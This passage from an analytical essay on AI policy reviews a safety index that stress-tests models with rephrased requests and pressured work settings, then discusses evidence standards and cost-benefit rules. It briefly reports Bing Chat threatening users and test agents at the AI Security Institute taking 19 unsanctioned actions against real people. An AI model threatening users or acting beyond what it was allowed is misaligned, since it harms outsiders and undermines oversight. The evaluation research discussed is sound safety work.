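Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested what happens when someone rephrases the question. Their Systemic Risk Index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the Code's four dangers. A higher score means safer behaviour.

The researchers gave each model every item in its original form and in four altered versions, which changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They then placed the request in a realistic work setting, with invented documents and some pressure to complete the task. They left the original versions out of the final score because models may have seen those questions in training.

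The index can show either a model's average over the altered versions and work settings or its worst result on each item. Scores fell by between 14 and 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues switched from the average to the worst case:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
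| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and Llama have the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower. The worst-case score is more relevant to deliberate misuse because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works, while the average describes what happens to people who ask once.

Random failures alone can cause a fall of this kind, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a particular weakness. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time and its failures are random. It would respond safely to all five versions of a request only 59% of the time, so its score would drop by 31 points. An attacker could still exploit those failures, but the developer would need a different remedy than for a model that always fails when the request sounds casual.

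Claude Sonnet 5 scored about five points higher in the realistic work settings than on the original questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 21 points lower. A regulator who used only the original questions would have seen a 14-point gap between the two models, rather than the 39-point gap in the more realistic settings.

The index mostly measures whether a model behaves safely, not how much damage it could do. A weak model that agrees to everything may be less dangerous than a brilliant one that refuses 95% of the time. Emmerson and colleagues deal with this by letting users of the dashboard include capability in the score:

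score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a separate index, and w is the weight the user gives to capability, from 0 to 1. Suppose a powerful model scores 73 for safety and 55 for capability, and a weak one scores 36 and 10. With equal weights, both get a combined score of about 57. The formula shows the trade-off between safety and capability, but nobody has a scientific reason to prefer one weight over another, and the choice can change the ranking substantially.

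There are other reasons to be cautious about the index. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of altered requests tested the same harm as the originals, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. In a survey of 21 users, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the users rated their own understanding, but officials who receive such scores could easily misunderstand their limits too.

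### How much proof should a regulator demand?

Neither tests nor risk models can settle the matter, so regulators still have to choose between acting on thin evidence and perhaps acting too late. This is called the evidence dilemma. According to the first International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities improve suddenly. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 edition that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

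Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and researchers had identified security weaknesses long before 1988, when a student released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected computers within a day. By the time the internet had become commercial, its insecure design was very hard to change. The example supports early action, but it also shows that early decisions of any kind are hard to reverse, so a badly written law could also last a long time.

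Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence of a danger before regulating can prevent that evidence from being gathered. Much of the relevant evidence is inside companies, which have little reason to publish it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If legislators won't require such reports until somebody demonstrates a danger, and nobody can demonstrate it without the reports, the requirement may be delayed for a very long time.

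They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have received money from the companies they would have to criticise. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch, and those successes helped engineers neglect warnings. Nine successes were very weak evidence of safety, since they were compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

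Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it proves less than they suggest. Tobacco companies hid their own research confirming the harm, and a sceptic who has seen the available evidence on AI and finds it thin isn't doing the same thing. Casper and colleagues also count Newsom's veto among the calls for evidence, although he had rejected waiting for a catastrophe.

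Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how they do it, such as a duty to test the model and write down the results. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules are meant to improve that understanding. A food regulator who doesn't know whether an ingredient is harmful has a weak case for banning it but a good one for requiring manufacturers to list it.

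### Does theory count as evidence?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should count theory, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. For example, they say people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode.

Bommasani and colleagues are right that prediction can be evidence, but the example of a nuclear explosion makes prediction look more reliable than it is for AI. Physicists can predict the explosion because they have a precise, thoroughly tested theory of what happens inside the bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's abilities lead to social harm, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

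Their other example, climate research, is closer to the situation in AI. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, well before most of it had happened, while the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. Those predictions deserved attention early because they agreed with independent research and anyone could check them against temperatures as the years passed. Regulators could come to trust AI risk models in a similar way. If the models correctly predict how many small companies will suffer AI-assisted attacks next year, their estimates of the risk to power grids become more believable.

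Many sceptics would not go that far. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing AI policy on probability estimates; on this view, a speculative number is not evidence, even when it is used in a formula.

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their cause. Safety researchers increasingly support this idea too. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes resilience one of four main research areas because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is insufficient.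 Its priorities include patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The case for resilience is strongest where prevention is weakest, as with models that anyone can download. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. Screening DNA orders, for example, works whichever model an attacker uses, and a regulator can see that it is useful without estimating the probability of an AI disaster.

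Governments that invest in resilience still need estimates, because they can't protect everything equally. They have to decide whether the next €100 million should go to hospital computers or to DNA screening. Tests of models help them decide. If new models are good at finding flaws in software but poor at guiding laboratory work, hospital computers should probably come first.

### When would a rule pay for itself?

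A regulator who can't estimate a probability can often still work out how high it would have to be to justify a rule. Suppose a rule costs €1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would do €100 billion of damage. If that chance is p, the rule prevents an expected loss of:

0.5 × p × €100 billion = p × €50 billion

This equals the rule's cost of €1 billion when p, the yearly chance, is 2%. The rule pays for itself if the chance is higher, but the money would do more good elsewhere if it is lower.

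The answer depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Yearly cost of the rule | Damage from the disaster | Reduction in its chance | The rule pays if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €100 billion | 50% | 2% |
| €1 billion | €100 billion | 10% | 10% |
| €1 billion | €1 trillion | 50% | 0.2% |
| €50 million | €100 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
| €1 billion | €1 billion | 50% | Never |

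The harm in the last row is roughly the size of California's property damage threshold. Even if such a disaster were certain every year, halving its chance would save an average of only €500 million a year. An expensive rule therefore makes sense only if it reduces the risk of much larger disasters or also prevents many smaller harms.

With this calculation, the two camps need to agree only on whether the chance is above the break-even point, not on whether it is 0.5% or 8%. If a rule is cheap, that point may be so low that even a sceptic accepts that the chance is above it. The camps will still disagree about expensive rules, and AI's record won't help them because it is too short to distinguish a yearly chance of 2% from one of 0.2%.

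The method has weaknesses. It requires somebody to put a price on deaths. It also treats a 2% chance of losing €100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of €2 billion, although most people would pay extra to avoid the larger disaster. The most doubtful number is often how much a rule would reduce the risk, though the rule's supporters tend to argue about how terrible the disaster would be. As the table shows, a rule that reduces the chance of disaster by 10% instead of 50% is justified only if the disaster is five times as likely.

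### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps agree most about rules meant to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. When they checked in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the US federal government had fully adopted one. California's SB 53 has since required several of them.

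Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article for demanding strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. Bommasani was its first author, and Li Fei-Fei, who co-led the California report, was a co-author. So the disagreement seems to be mostly about restrictions, and much less about whether companies should disclose what they know.

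The earlier example shows how to value such evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks the yearly chance of the €100 billion disaster is either 5% or 0.1%, and considers both equally likely. The average is 2.55%, so the regulator adopts the €1 billion rule and expects a net benefit of €275 million a year. If it knew the true figure, it would adopt the rule only in the 5% case, where the net benefit is €1.5 billion. The expected benefit would then be half that, €750 million, so knowing the true figure is worth up to €475 million a year. Real tests fall well short of certainty and are worth less, but a testing requirement that costs €20 million wouldn't have to be very informative to pay for itself.

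Casper and colleagues say that these measures are generally far less burdensome than substantive rules, and that large developers have already promised to take many of them. They call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible". That seems fair if registering means filling in a form with a few facts about the model. The claim of a light burden is less convincing for outside risk assessments, and they do not estimate the total cost of all 15 measures.

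Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations of advanced AI are expensive and technically complex, and that few organisations have the expertise and computing power to do them rigorously. The developer often chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the audit covers, and may be able to stop the auditor from publishing bad results. Proposals to make auditors more independent include a common fund to pay them, a regulator that assigns them in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

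An auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the answers may also miss dangers that its training data or inner workings would reveal. But giving more outsiders deep access creates more ways for thieves to steal the model. Ziosi and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to balance these risks. A reasonable compromise might be to give a few auditors deep access on the developer's secure computers, though this would worsen the shortage of qualified auditors.

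Tests can also do damage. The AI Security Institute is a public body with no product to sell, yet its AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. If a law makes companies run many more hacking tests, some of those tests will probably also affect outsiders. The law should therefore set standards for how well tests are isolated as well as how thorough they are.

The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and then published a good incident report with details that other testers can learn from. The report gives the number of runs and attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

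Fear of lawsuits affects a company's internal records as well as its incident reports. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help somebody sue the company, so a careful company may prefer not to write its concerns down at all. They think mandatory documentation would remove this incentive, because courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. This would probably help, but lawyers might teach engineers to fill in the forms as blandly as possible. Whistleblower protection is a partial remedy, because a bland form is risky if a colleague can safely contradict it.

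Some developers worry that rules requiring them to produce evidence will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is how policy ought to work. They are right in principle, but the worry is understandable, because a regulator could add a restriction after every alarming test result and keep ordering more tests when the results are reassuring.

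The opposite danger is that legislators keep collecting reports instead of making decisions. A regulator can reduce both problems by announcing in advance what it will do with test results. For example, it could say that developers may sell a model only to vetted customers if the model takes over a realistic, actively defended network in more than half of its attempts, and that a category of model will need less testing if it stays below 5% for two years. The exact thresholds would be debatable, and the regulator would have to replace the test whenever models became too capable for it.
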